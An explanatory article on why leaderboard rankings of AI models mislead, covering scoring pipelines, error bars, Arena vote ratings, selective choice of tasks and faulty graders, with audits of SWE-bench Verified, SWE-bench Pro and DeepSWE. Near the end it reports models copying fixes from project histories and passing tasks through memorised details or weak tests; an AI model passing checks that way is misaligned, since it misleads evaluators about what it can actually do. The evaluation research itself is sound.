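# Misleading rankings of AI models: how aggregation, selection and faulty evaluation produce them, and how to audit them

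## How a model gets its place in a ranking

A ranking of AI models orders them by score, highest first. Most rankings cover large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and most appear on a leaderboard, a public table that its operator updates as new models come out. Developers quote their leaderboard places when they release a model, and companies consult leaderboards when choosing one. Under the European Union's AI Act, the kind of tests behind these rankings also help determine which general-purpose models carry systemic risk (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025).

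A ranking reduces thousands of answers to a single order, and that order can be wrong even if nobody has changed a model. The evaluator may have run or marked the test badly, picked tasks that favor one model, or combined the scores using a rule that determines which model wins. The top model may also have been lucky. Each of these faults arises at a specific step between asking the questions and publishing the ranking.

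### From a question to a rank

An item is one question or task with a rule for judging the answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of items that evaluators use to test models. A suite is several benchmarks whose scores an evaluator reports together or combines. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" where many others use "benchmark".

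Suppose a benchmark has 500 multiple-choice questions about computer security. One is which of four weaknesses lets an attacker read a database through a web form, and the correct answer in the key is B. The software and settings that put the questions to a model and score its answers are called a harness. The harness puts the question in a prompt with an instruction to reply with a single letter, and sends it to the model with a limit on the length of the reply. The model writes two sentences of reasoning and then "B". The harness has to find the answer in that text, perhaps by taking the last capital letter that stands alone. A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, compares the letter with the key and records a 1 because they match.

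That 1 goes into a table of per-item results, with a row for each item and a column for each model. Once the model has answered all 500 questions, the harness averages its column, so 390 correct answers give a score of 78%. If the benchmark belongs to a suite, another rule combines this score with the model's scores on the suite's other benchmarks. The operator sorts the models by final score and publishes the list.

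Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, who audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), write this chain as a set of nested functions. For a given benchmark, the score S of a model m is

S(m) = A( E( I( m, P( D ) ) ) )

The formula reads from the inside outwards:

- D is the dataset: the items and their answer key, which limit what the benchmark can measure at all.
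- P is the prompt: the instructions, worked examples and chat format in which the model meets each item.
- I is inference, which means running the model: how the software picks each next word, how long the reply may grow, and which characters make it stop.
- E is extraction and scoring: how the harness finds the answer in the reply, how the grader marks it, and whether an unreadable reply counts as wrong or drops out of the total.
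- A is aggregation: the rule that turns many results into one score.

The evaluation pipeline is everything between the test items and the published score. The model produces the replies, and the evaluator decides the rest, including the prompt, the length limit and how replies are read. A score therefore depends on both the model and the evaluator's choices. For example, a model that answers 390 of 500 items correctly scores 78% if unreadable replies count as failures. If 60 of its 110 failures were replies that the harness could not read, and the evaluator leaves those out of the total, the score becomes 390 out of 440, or 89%.

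Shifting every model's score by the same amount wouldn't change the ranking, but many pipeline choices affect some models more than others. For example, a tight length limit cuts off a model that reasons at length before it answers but has no effect on a terse one, so the two can swap places even though neither model has changed.

### Scores on fixed items

The older kind of ranking puts the same items to every model and sorts the models by the share they get right. It is cheap, and other people can repeat it. The share is still an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. A different draw would have produced a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. Where each item scores either 0 or 1,

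standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

with p the share correct and n the number of items. For the model with 78% on 500 items this comes to √(0.78 × 0.22 / 500), or about 1.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from about 74.4% to 81.6%. If evaluators drew fresh sets of 500 items again and again and built an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the model's true rate.

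The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many items. HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, has only 164 items, and a score of 78% on it has a standard error of 3.2 points. The same score on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, has a standard error of 0.6 points. Both figures assume that the items are independent, but ten questions about a single passage of text provide less information than ten unrelated ones. The formula also doesn't cover faults in the pipeline. If the answer key is wrong on one item in twenty, the score is distorted as much with 5,000 items as with 500, but the standard error is smaller, so the result looks more trustworthy.

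Miller says the usual practice in the industry is to print the highest score in bold, without necessarily testing whether the lead is larger than chance would produce. He recommends printing the number of items and the standard error beside each score.

### Votes on pairs of answers

Many requests, such as writing a cover letter or planning a holiday, have no single correct answer, and different people would judge the results by different standards. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, avoided this problem by asking people only which of two answers they preferred. Their website, now called Arena, opened in April 2023 and collected about 240,000 votes in its first nine months. Its ranking has since become the best known of this kind.

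*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how one vote works. A visitor types any prompt and receives two answers side by side, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, declaring a tie, or rejecting both as bad. The site names the models only after the vote. It also chooses which two models to pair, and changes the odds of each pairing as models are added or removed.

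The obvious way to turn votes into a ranking would be to count how often each model wins. As Singh, Nan and colleagues explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a count of wins ignores the strength of the opposition, so a model that mostly met weak rivals would look better than it is. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a formula from 1952 that gives each contestant one strength and predicts the result of any contest from the difference between two strengths. On the scale that chess ratings made familiar, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, the chance that model A beats model B is

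P(A beats B) = 1 / ( 1 + 10^( (R(B) − R(A)) / 400 ) )

where R(A) and R(B) are the two ratings. Chiang and colleagues write the same relation with natural logarithms, and multiplying their strengths by about 174 converts them to this scale. Leaving ties aside, a lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of contests. A lead of 11 points means about 52%, close to a coin toss. Only differences count: adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction, so a rating of 1,500 has no meaning by itself.

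The ratings are the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues give less weight to each vote from a pairing that the site showed often, so that these pairings do not dominate the result. The method can rank models that were never paired with each other. If A beats B in 64% of their contests and B beats C in 64% of theirs, A is rated 200 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would beat C about 76% of the time.

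Singh and colleagues list three assumptions behind that prediction: the votes are an unbiased sample, strength carries over from one opponent to the next, and a chain of contests connects every model to every other. Real preferences can violate the second assumption, for instance when voters prefer A to B for its prose, B to C for its code, and C to A for its jokes. Chiang and colleagues argue that even where the formula does not describe people's choices exactly, the fitted ratings still settle on definite values as votes accumulate, with a margin of error that can be calculated. The margin of error around a rating can therefore still be valid, but the win rate predicted for a particular pair may be wrong.

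Margins of error matter at the top of the table, where ratings are close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese digest of Arena's tables, listed Anthropic's claude-fable-5 first in the overall ranking for the week to 6 September 2026, at 1507 ± 5, and the same company's claude-opus-4-6-high second, at 1505 ± 4. A two-point lead corresponds to winning 50.3% of contests, and the two intervals overlap from 1502 to 1509.

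Arena shows this uncertainty in a column called the rank spread, which gives the best and worst places a model could hold given every model's confidence interval. Arena defines the best place as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst place is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval. The spread can be very wide for a model with few votes. On one Arena table, a Xiaomi model with about 4,000 votes ranked eleventh with a score of 1491 ± 9 and a rank spread of 5 to 24.

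### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of the same models agree. It is the number of pairs of models that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

Suppose a coding benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and a mathematics benchmark ranks them A, C, B. Both benchmarks place A above B and A above C, but they order B and C differently. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs ordered the same way minus the number ordered differently, divided by the total number of pairs, so here it is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. Tau would be 1 if the mathematics benchmark also ranked the models A, B, C, and −1 if it ranked them C, B, A. Unrelated rankings have a tau near 0 because about as many pairs match as conflict. When models tie, evaluators often use tau-b, a variant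 that corrects for ties.

Kendall's tau gives every place in a ranking equal weight, so two rankings can have a high tau and different winners. If two rankings of ten models differ only in the order of the top two, they agree on 44 of the 45 pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (44 − 1) / 45, or 0.96. Tau would be the same if they differed only in the order of the bottom two.

### What a first place may mean

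People who read that a model came first tend to confuse four claims: that it scored highest on the test, that it would score highest on new items of the same kind, that it is the most capable model, and that it is the best one for their own purpose. Evidence for one of these claims often does not support the next.

If two models score 78% and 77% on the 500 security questions, the leader got five more answers right. Provided that the harness and the answer key worked, it did score higher on those questions, but it might not on 500 new ones, because each score has a standard error of nearly two points. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The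 institute compared 22 models on three benchmarks and warned that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. An evaluator who cares only about those exact items can use benchmark accuracy, but most readers want to know how a model will do on new questions, so they need generalized accuracy. In a ranking by votes, the equivalent of new questions is new visitors with new prompts.

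More items would settle which model is better at questions of this kind, but not which is more capable at computer security. The 500 questions test whether a model can recognise the name of a weakness, while a security engineer has to find one in a running system. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is meant to measure. The International Network advises evaluators to define that concept, and to list what the test leaves out, before they run anything. In discussing their own audit, Berriche and colleagues note that a benchmark can be reproducible and consistent and still fail to measure the ability it is claimed to represent. Calling a model "most capable" without naming an ability is even harder to support, because a model can lead in mathematics and trail in translation.

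The best model for a particular use also depends on the user. For an application that serves customers, for example, the International Network recommends testing with prompts, conversations and difficulty close to those of the real service. Arena partly does this by ranking models separately on prompts from particular occupations, and it lists prices beside the ratings. In the September 2026 table, claude-fable-5 cost $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) and $50 per million output tokens. The model rated two points below it cost half as much.

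## Choosing the tasks

Whoever picks the tasks in a suite can influence the ranking before any model has answered an item, because models get credit only for the tasks included. Suppose model A beats model B by 5, 4 and 2 points on three tasks and loses by 1, 4 and 9 points on three others. B leads by half a point on the average of all six. An evaluator with room for only four tasks can choose them in 15 ways. A has the higher average in six of these suites, by up to 2.5 points, and B has it in the other nine, by up to 3, even though every score is correct. Anyone who knows roughly where each model is strong can therefore often predict the winner from the task list.

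The people who choose the tasks differ in what they know about models' scores. The maker of a suite often picks the tasks before the models that will later top the ranking exist. A developer announcing a new model usually already has the results when deciding which to show. An evaluator who shortens a benchmark to save money often uses earlier models' scores to decide which items to keep.

### The maker of a suite

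Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, measured how much the choice of tasks mattered in SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks. They averaged the scores of 55 models over different combinations of tasks and ranked the models again for each combination. Across the 70 possible combinations of four tasks, six different models came first at least once. The same combinations produced almost 60 different versions of the top three and about as many of the top five. These counts treat any change of order as a disagreement, so near-ties between similar models inflate them. A leaderboard that gives every model its own place also turns near-ties into differences in rank.

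Other suites behaved the same way. For the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, Dehghani and colleagues compared 32 image models on 19 tasks in three groups: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as satellite pictures and medical scans, and tasks about the layout of a scene. Each group had a different winner. The average Kendall's tau between the single-task rankings and the overall ranking was about 0.60, and for some tasks it was negative. In the Long Range Arena, which tests models on very long inputs, the top model of eleven stayed first when the researchers left out either text classification or text retrieval. It lost first place to one rival when they left out a path-finding task, and to another when they left out a task about nested lists.

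A suite can unintentionally favor one kind of model. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, was for years the standard test of general language understanding. Dehghani and colleagues point out that seven of its eight tasks ask the model to compare two or more pieces of text, which suits models designed to read the texts together. They also checked the papers with more than 500 citations on improving pretrained language models, and all of them reported GLUE results. Reviewers tend to ask for scores on the familiar suite, so an early choice of tasks can influence a field's research for years.

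More recent rankings also depend on the choice of tasks, but to very different degrees. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ranked 39 models for use in German public administration. Their summarization ranking averages results on four datasets: European Union legal documents, Swiss court decisions, and two collections the team built. Mistral Small 3.1 ranked fourth overall, although it came first on two datasets and 27th on the Swiss court decisions. Llama 3.3 70B placed between second and fourth on three datasets and 24th on the court decisions. A court that chose either model by its overall rank would get one that more than 20 others outperformed at summarizing court decisions.

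Dalerci and colleagues also recomputed their rankings without the datasets they had built. They measured agreement with Spearman's ρ, which, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1 but works from the distance each model moves. If no models tie,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where d is the difference between a model's two places and n is the number of models. The rankings with and without the team's own datasets agreed at 0.91 for summarization and 0.88 for question answering. Even so, 12 of the 39 models moved five or more places in summarization and 16 did in question answering. Three of the top ten changed in summarization, and four in question answering.

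Two rankings can have a high ρ even when many models change places. For example, if 40 ranked models are split into consecutive blocks of eight, and the top four in each block swap places with the bottom four, every model moves four places and the winner drops to fifth, but ρ is still 0.94.

Some of the movement in the German rankings may be noise, because one of the team's own datasets has only 40 documents and counts as much as datasets with more than 800. When the team tested for this, leaving out its datasets changed the summarization scores of 30 of the 39 models by more than chance would explain. This doesn't rule out noise in the rankings, because a harder dataset lowers every model's score whether or not it changes their order.

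In *FLAVOURBENCH*, Chen and Hayretci (2026) found a much steadier order among 27 recent models, including Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. Each of their 534 tasks asks for three ingredients out of eight, for example to replace a cheese in a recipe, and a fixed table gives each of the 56 possible answers a score. A task counted only if all 27 models had given a readable answer, so the choice of models affected the choice of tasks. When Chen and Hayretci removed Claude Fable 5, which had constrained the list most, and applied the filter again, 71% of the original tasks remained. The scores of the other 26 models changed by 0.65 points on average, ρ between the old and new order was 0.955, and the same model led. About 93% of pairs of models kept their order (Kendall's tau of 0.86).

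The choice of tasks affected first place more than the overall order. Chen and Hayretci drew 5,000 random subsets, each containing 270 of the 534 tasks, and ranked the models on each. The median ρ between the subset rankings and the full ranking was 0.952, but the overall leader, Grok 4.6, came first in only 46.1% of the subsets. On all the tasks, it scored 65.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.0.

The new filter in FlavourBench replaced some ingredient puzzles with others of the same design, whereas the German team removed whole collections of documents. A ranking that stays the same when similar tasks are exchanged can still change when someone adds or removes a different kind of task. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports a case in between, in which several sampling methods produced different mixes of questions. A typical model's accuracy varied by 3.4 percentage points across the mixes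 in English and by 5.0 in Korean. The overall ranking stayed broadly the same, but some models changed places.

### The developer at a release

A developer announcing a model can show only some benchmark results without changing the benchmarks themselves. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied which benchmarks developers chose to show in 2025. They picked 11 prominent developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, based on their standing in Arena and in Stanford's AI Index. For each of 139 model releases, they read the main announcement, usually a press release or blog post, and recorded by hand every benchmark it mentioned. They merged variants of the same test and excluded technical papers and model cards, which describe models in more detail.

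The resulting dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks, with little overlap between developers. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 each appeared in only one release. The most popular benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analyzed. The tenth most popular appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16%. Two announcements may therefore have few benchmarks in common. In 36 cases, a developer reported results on a benchmark it had helped create.

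Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks less as standard measurements than to tell a story of progress that serves their market position. Their data show clearly that the announcements are hard to compare, but are weaker evidence of why, because the dataset records only what developers highlighted, not which other tests they ran or the results. Announcements might also share few benchmarks for innocent reasons. The researchers included models that generate images, audio or video, for which a mathematics competition would be pointless. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025, too late for the year's first releases. A developer may also drop a test because nearly every new model passes it.

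Results on the omitted benchmarks would be better evidence of motive. If a developer's models regularly did worse against rivals on the benchmarks it left out than on those it reported, the most likely explanation would be that it chose which to report based on the results. Outsiders can check this if they have access to both the model and the omitted benchmarks.

In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) showed how selecting datasets can make a deliberately empty idea look like an improvement. Their archive held 85 datasets of time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heartbeat traces. The usual baseline method assigns a new series to the class of the most similar series whose class is already known. The researchers changed this method by discarding the first quarter of every series before comparing them. They then wrote a mock report on 20 of the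 datasets, in which the new method beat the baseline every time, reducing the error rate by 0.8 to 6.8 percentage points.

All the figures in the mock report were real, but they covered only 20 of the archive's 85 datasets. If a win is an improvement of at least one point, the method won on 19 of the 85 and lost or drew on 66. All 19 wins were in the report. On one of the omitted datasets, the error rate rose by 23 points. Dau and colleagues cite published papers that tested on 11, 22 or 48 of the archive's datasets without explaining the choice. They note that an outsider can't tell an innocent subset from one chosen to favor the method, though they don't allege cheating in these papers.

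Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets can change a method's rank. They ran 13 forecasting methods on a collection of standard datasets, ranked the methods on subsets of different sizes, and looked for the subset on which each method ranked highest. With four datasets, which they describe as typical of published studies, they could make 46% of the methods rank first and 77% rank in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were about 54% and 92%. With six, 77% of the methods could still reach the top three.

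Any method that wins on at least one dataset can be made to look best by reporting only that dataset. Two of the methods, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet Roque and colleagues could still present Informer as the best on five datasets and TCN as the best on six. These figures show what deliberate selection could achieve, not how often researchers do it. They also come from forecasting methods, and language models may vary less across datasets. Honest researchers can reduce their risk of error by adding datasets. Going from three to six cut the chance of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

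### The evaluator on a budget

Running a large benchmark on many models is expensive, and much of the work may be redundant. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) reports that the scores of 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rise and fall together. Models that are good at college chemistry, for example, are usually good at high-school chemistry too. A few well-chosen benchmarks should therefore predict the others. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports that five of 14 benchmarks for models that read images ranked 231 models in almost the same order as the full set did (ρ = 0.988). The five were the best combination for those same 231 models, so the correlation may be lower for new ones.

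Evaluators can also cut individual items. *tinyBenchmarks*, a method from 2024, estimated models' scores on all of MMLU from 100 selected items, less than 1% of the total, with an average error under 2%. That is accurate enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank leading models whose scores are a point apart.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, asked how far apart two models must score on a full benchmark before a shortened version reliably ranks them in the same order. Earlier work had suggested keeping as few as ten items. With very small selections, no method could consistently order two models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When the researchers compared only 8-billion-parameter models on 25 items, more than half of the pairwise comparisons were unlikely to match the full benchmark.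 Ordering models with similar scores often took as many as 250 items, and at that size a random sample did about as well as a carefully chosen one.

Shortened benchmarks are least reliable for new models of unknown ability, which are the ones evaluators most need to rank. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, used 19 benchmarks to test 11 methods of predicting a full score from a few items. Every method relied on new models resembling those used to build it, and accuracy fell markedly for stronger models. One likely reason is that items that separated last year's models well may be easy for all of this year's.

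Random selection avoids this dependence on old models, but *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) shows that the score on a random 20% of the items, though usually close to the full score, is occasionally far off. An evaluator who draws a single subset can't tell which has happened. The paper proposes running a few "probe" models on a larger random pool, drawing many candidate subsets from it, and keeping one on which the probes' average score closely matches their average on the pool. Because the ranked models' results aren't used to choose the subset, the evaluator can't favor one of those models by picking items on which it did well. How short a benchmark can safely be depends on its purpose. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) finds that small subsets often preserve the general order, but stricter targets require larger ones.

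### Checks on a task list

The most direct safeguard is to fix the rule for selecting tasks before anyone sees the results. From about 2006 to 2011, researchers who wanted the UCR archive had to promise informally to test on all its datasets. Dau and colleagues recall that some used only a few anyway, so a rule like this needs a public record. Chen and Hayretci built their rule into a program that sorted the tasks with a hash function, which in effect shuffles them reproducibly. From each category, the program took the first 89 tasks that every model had answered readably, and it read the models' answers and scores only after the list was final. A developer could do something similar by publishing its list of benchmarks before it tests the finished model, or by reusing the list from its previous release.

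A fixed rule for choosing tasks can leave some out. Dau and colleagues praise one team that tested on 17 datasets and explained that it had chosen small ones because its algorithm was slow. That reason is unrelated to which method would win. But a list fixed in advance can still be unrepresentative. The eight tasks in GLUE were public from the start, but seven of them favored the same type of model.

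Evaluators should also list the tasks they left out, with the reason for each omission and any results they already had. Dau and colleagues reject lack of space as an excuse, because a single scatter plot can cover any number of datasets and the full table can go online. If a developer publishes no such list, a reader can draft one by comparing the new announcement with the one for the developer's previous release and with rivals' recent announcements. If a benchmark appears in all of those but not in the new announcement, it is worth asking why the developer left it out.

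Anyone who has every model's score on every task can also test how much the order depends on the selection. For a suite of eight tasks, the evaluator can rank the models on all 70 combinations of four. For a larger suite, a thousand random subsets containing half the tasks are enough. The evaluator combines the scores by the suite's own rule each time, then records how often each model comes first and its best and worst ranks. A model that leads in 95% of the subsets doesn't owe its position to a handful of tasks, while one that leads in 46% has close competitors. Half-size subsets contain fewer items, which adds some noise, so the test slightly overstates how much the order depends on the selection. Random subsets also tend to keep some tasks of every kind. To check whether the order depends on one group of tasks, the evaluator can remove each whole group in turn, as Dalerci and colleagues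 did with their own datasets.

The same calculation can expose a selective announcement. Suppose a developer reports five benchmarks on which its model comes first, and outsiders have tested that model and its rivals on 20, including those five. There are 15,504 ways to choose five benchmarks from 20. If the model leads in 60% of these selections, the developer's choice was unremarkable. If it leads in only 1%, the developer has reported one of the few selections that put its model first, and should explain how it chose those five benchmarks. The calculation can't detect a weakness in a skill that none of the 20 benchmarks tests.

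## Checking the tasks, answer keys and graders

Even a well-chosen set of tasks produces a misleading ranking if the grader marks answers incorrectly. The grader may reject a correct answer, which makes a model look weaker than it is, or accept a wrong one, which makes it look stronger. Many benchmarks have both problems, so a score can be too low or too high.

### How correct answers fail and wrong ones pass

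Sometimes the answer key is wrong. One item in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, shows a fresco of the Annunciation by Fra Angelico and asks what kind of building he made it for. The answer in the key is a royal palace. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that he painted it for the convent of San Marco in Florence. A model that correctly picks "religious institution" is therefore marked wrong.

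Software tasks rarely have a single correct answer, so the grader runs tests on the model's code. These tests can require something that wasn't in the task description. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task based on a user's report that a setting for a function in a Python library had no effect. To pass, a model's fix had to display a warning in the exact words that the library's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

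Tests can also be too weak. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model had to add a feature for filling a list in reverse order. One solution copied the new items straight into the old list. This works when the new items come from somewhere else, as they did in all the official tests, but not when a programmer uses the feature to reverse a list in place. The list 1, 2, 3 then becomes 1, 2, 1 instead of 3, 2, 1, because the solution overwrites the 3 before copying it.

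In other cases, the task and the grader contradict each other. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. The grading script searched the list for drug names, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

Many tasks have several correct answers. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, notes that many different programs can meet the same specification, so graders should judge code by what it does. If a grader accepts only exact matches with the key, the ranking depends on which correct answer the key's author wrote down. Suppose each of 100 questions has a short and a long correct answer, and models A and B each answer 80 correctly. A gives 60 short answers and 20 long ones, while B gives 48 short and 32 long. A wins 60 to 48 if the key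 contains the short answers, but B wins 32 to 20 if it contains the long ones. A grader that accepts both forms gives each model 80.

Some graders give credit even when the agent has not done the task. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, models that use tools to work through a task in steps. Some of its requests are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%, so it would have ranked lower.

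### SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code. The model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the harness runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set failed before the project's developers fixed the problem and passed afterwards, so it checks whether the patch works. The other passed before and after, so it checks whether the patch broke anything else. The developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, so a different fix can be correct and still fail.

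By 2024, OpenAI was using SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, and suspected that the benchmark understated their ability. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers rating each task separately. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one developer found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of them. In August 2024, OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

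GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Part of the increase may be due to an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the review had removed impossible ones. The developers rated whether tests would reject good solutions. They had no separate rating for tests that would accept bad solutions, but could report them in a comment.

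Largely because of this review, the research group Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had problems. Even a rate that low can affect a close ranking. Zhu and colleagues cite research that found inadequate tests in 5.2% of the tasks and errors in 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. It gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). One was faulty grading. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks:

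- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One task asked for a diagram tool to read type hints in Python code, and its tests failed any patch that didn't include a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't describe. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests covered three, because the developers had fixed all three together.
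- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, all of which were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more flawed tasks among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. OpenAI competes on this benchmark, but its findings have some independent support. An auditing program built by Wang and colleagues flagged both of the tasks described above without access to OpenAI's post.

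The other reason was contamination: models had seen the tasks or their solutions during training. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce original fixes or exact details of task descriptions for some tasks. Contamination makes faulty tests more damaging to a ranking. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. An equally capable model that hadn't seen the notes would probably have failed.

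### SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, and the top score on the 731 public ones rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of all tasks. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, and some prompts were misleading or left out requirements. Other tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks,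 compared with 4.1% for the agents.

These counts cast doubt on the top score of 80.3%, which means passing 587 tasks. The agents' review left only 531 tasks that were not marked as broken, so the model must have passed at least 56 that were, perhaps because the tests were weak, it guessed an unstated requirement, or it remembered the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

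The company Datacurve built DeepSWE to try to avoid these faults. Epoch AI describes it as 113 original tasks with hand-written graders that check what the code does, not how the programmer wrote it. Datacurve compared it with SWE-bench Pro by taking 30 tasks from each, running ten model configurations three times, and asking an AI judge whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, SWE-bench Pro's graders accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's.

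In October 2026, Yao and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about DeepSWE. They audited 4,487 solutions that had passed on five coding benchmarks. For each solution, an AI agent listed the task's requirements and wrote new tests for those the solution might violate. It kept only the tests that the benchmark's own reference solution passed. A second agent then checked that each test required nothing beyond the task description. The researchers counted a solution as wrong if it failed any of the remaining tests.

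| Benchmark | Passing solutions judged wrong | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |

Across all five benchmarks, 34.4% of the passing solutions were wrong by this standard. Datacurve reported a much lower figure for DeepSWE, its own benchmark, but the two audits also applied different standards. Datacurve's judge decided whether a patch solved the problem, whereas Yao and colleagues' agents searched for any requirement it broke, including implied ones. A patch that does what the user mainly wanted but fails in a rare case could therefore pass the first audit and fail the second.

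It is also hard to tell whether a solution is bad or the task is vague. Yao and colleagues tried a simpler version of their audit on three of the benchmarks, reusing the tests written for one solution on other solutions to the same task. The full audit had rejected only about half of the solutions that the simpler version rejected, which they attribute mainly to vague prompts.

The rates in the table don't compare the benchmarks fairly either, because the solutions for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro all came from one model, while those for DeepSWE came from several. Yao and colleagues report corrected scores for each benchmark, not for each model, so their results suggest that scores are too high but don't show that any ranking is wrong.

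### Audits of other benchmarks

Coding benchmarks have had the most scrutiny, but audits of other benchmarks have found similar faults. Zhu and colleagues developed a checklist that assesses agent benchmarks mainly on task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity means that a passing grade shows that the agent succeeded. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and outcome validity in seven. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated agents' success by 31 percentage points because its tests covered too few kinds of input. Flawed text matching in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, inflated scores by 5.2%.

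Expert review can miss defects in a benchmark. ScienceAgentBench's creators and nine subject experts had checked its 102 data-analysis tasks over several rounds. Tu and colleagues then used language models to compare each task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment, and found 12 more defects that the creators confirmed. One task's instructions named a different file from the one the reference solution analyzed. On a set of 50 biology tasks, five models together found 83.3% of the problems that experts had identified independently. Auditing all 50 tasks cost less than $15.

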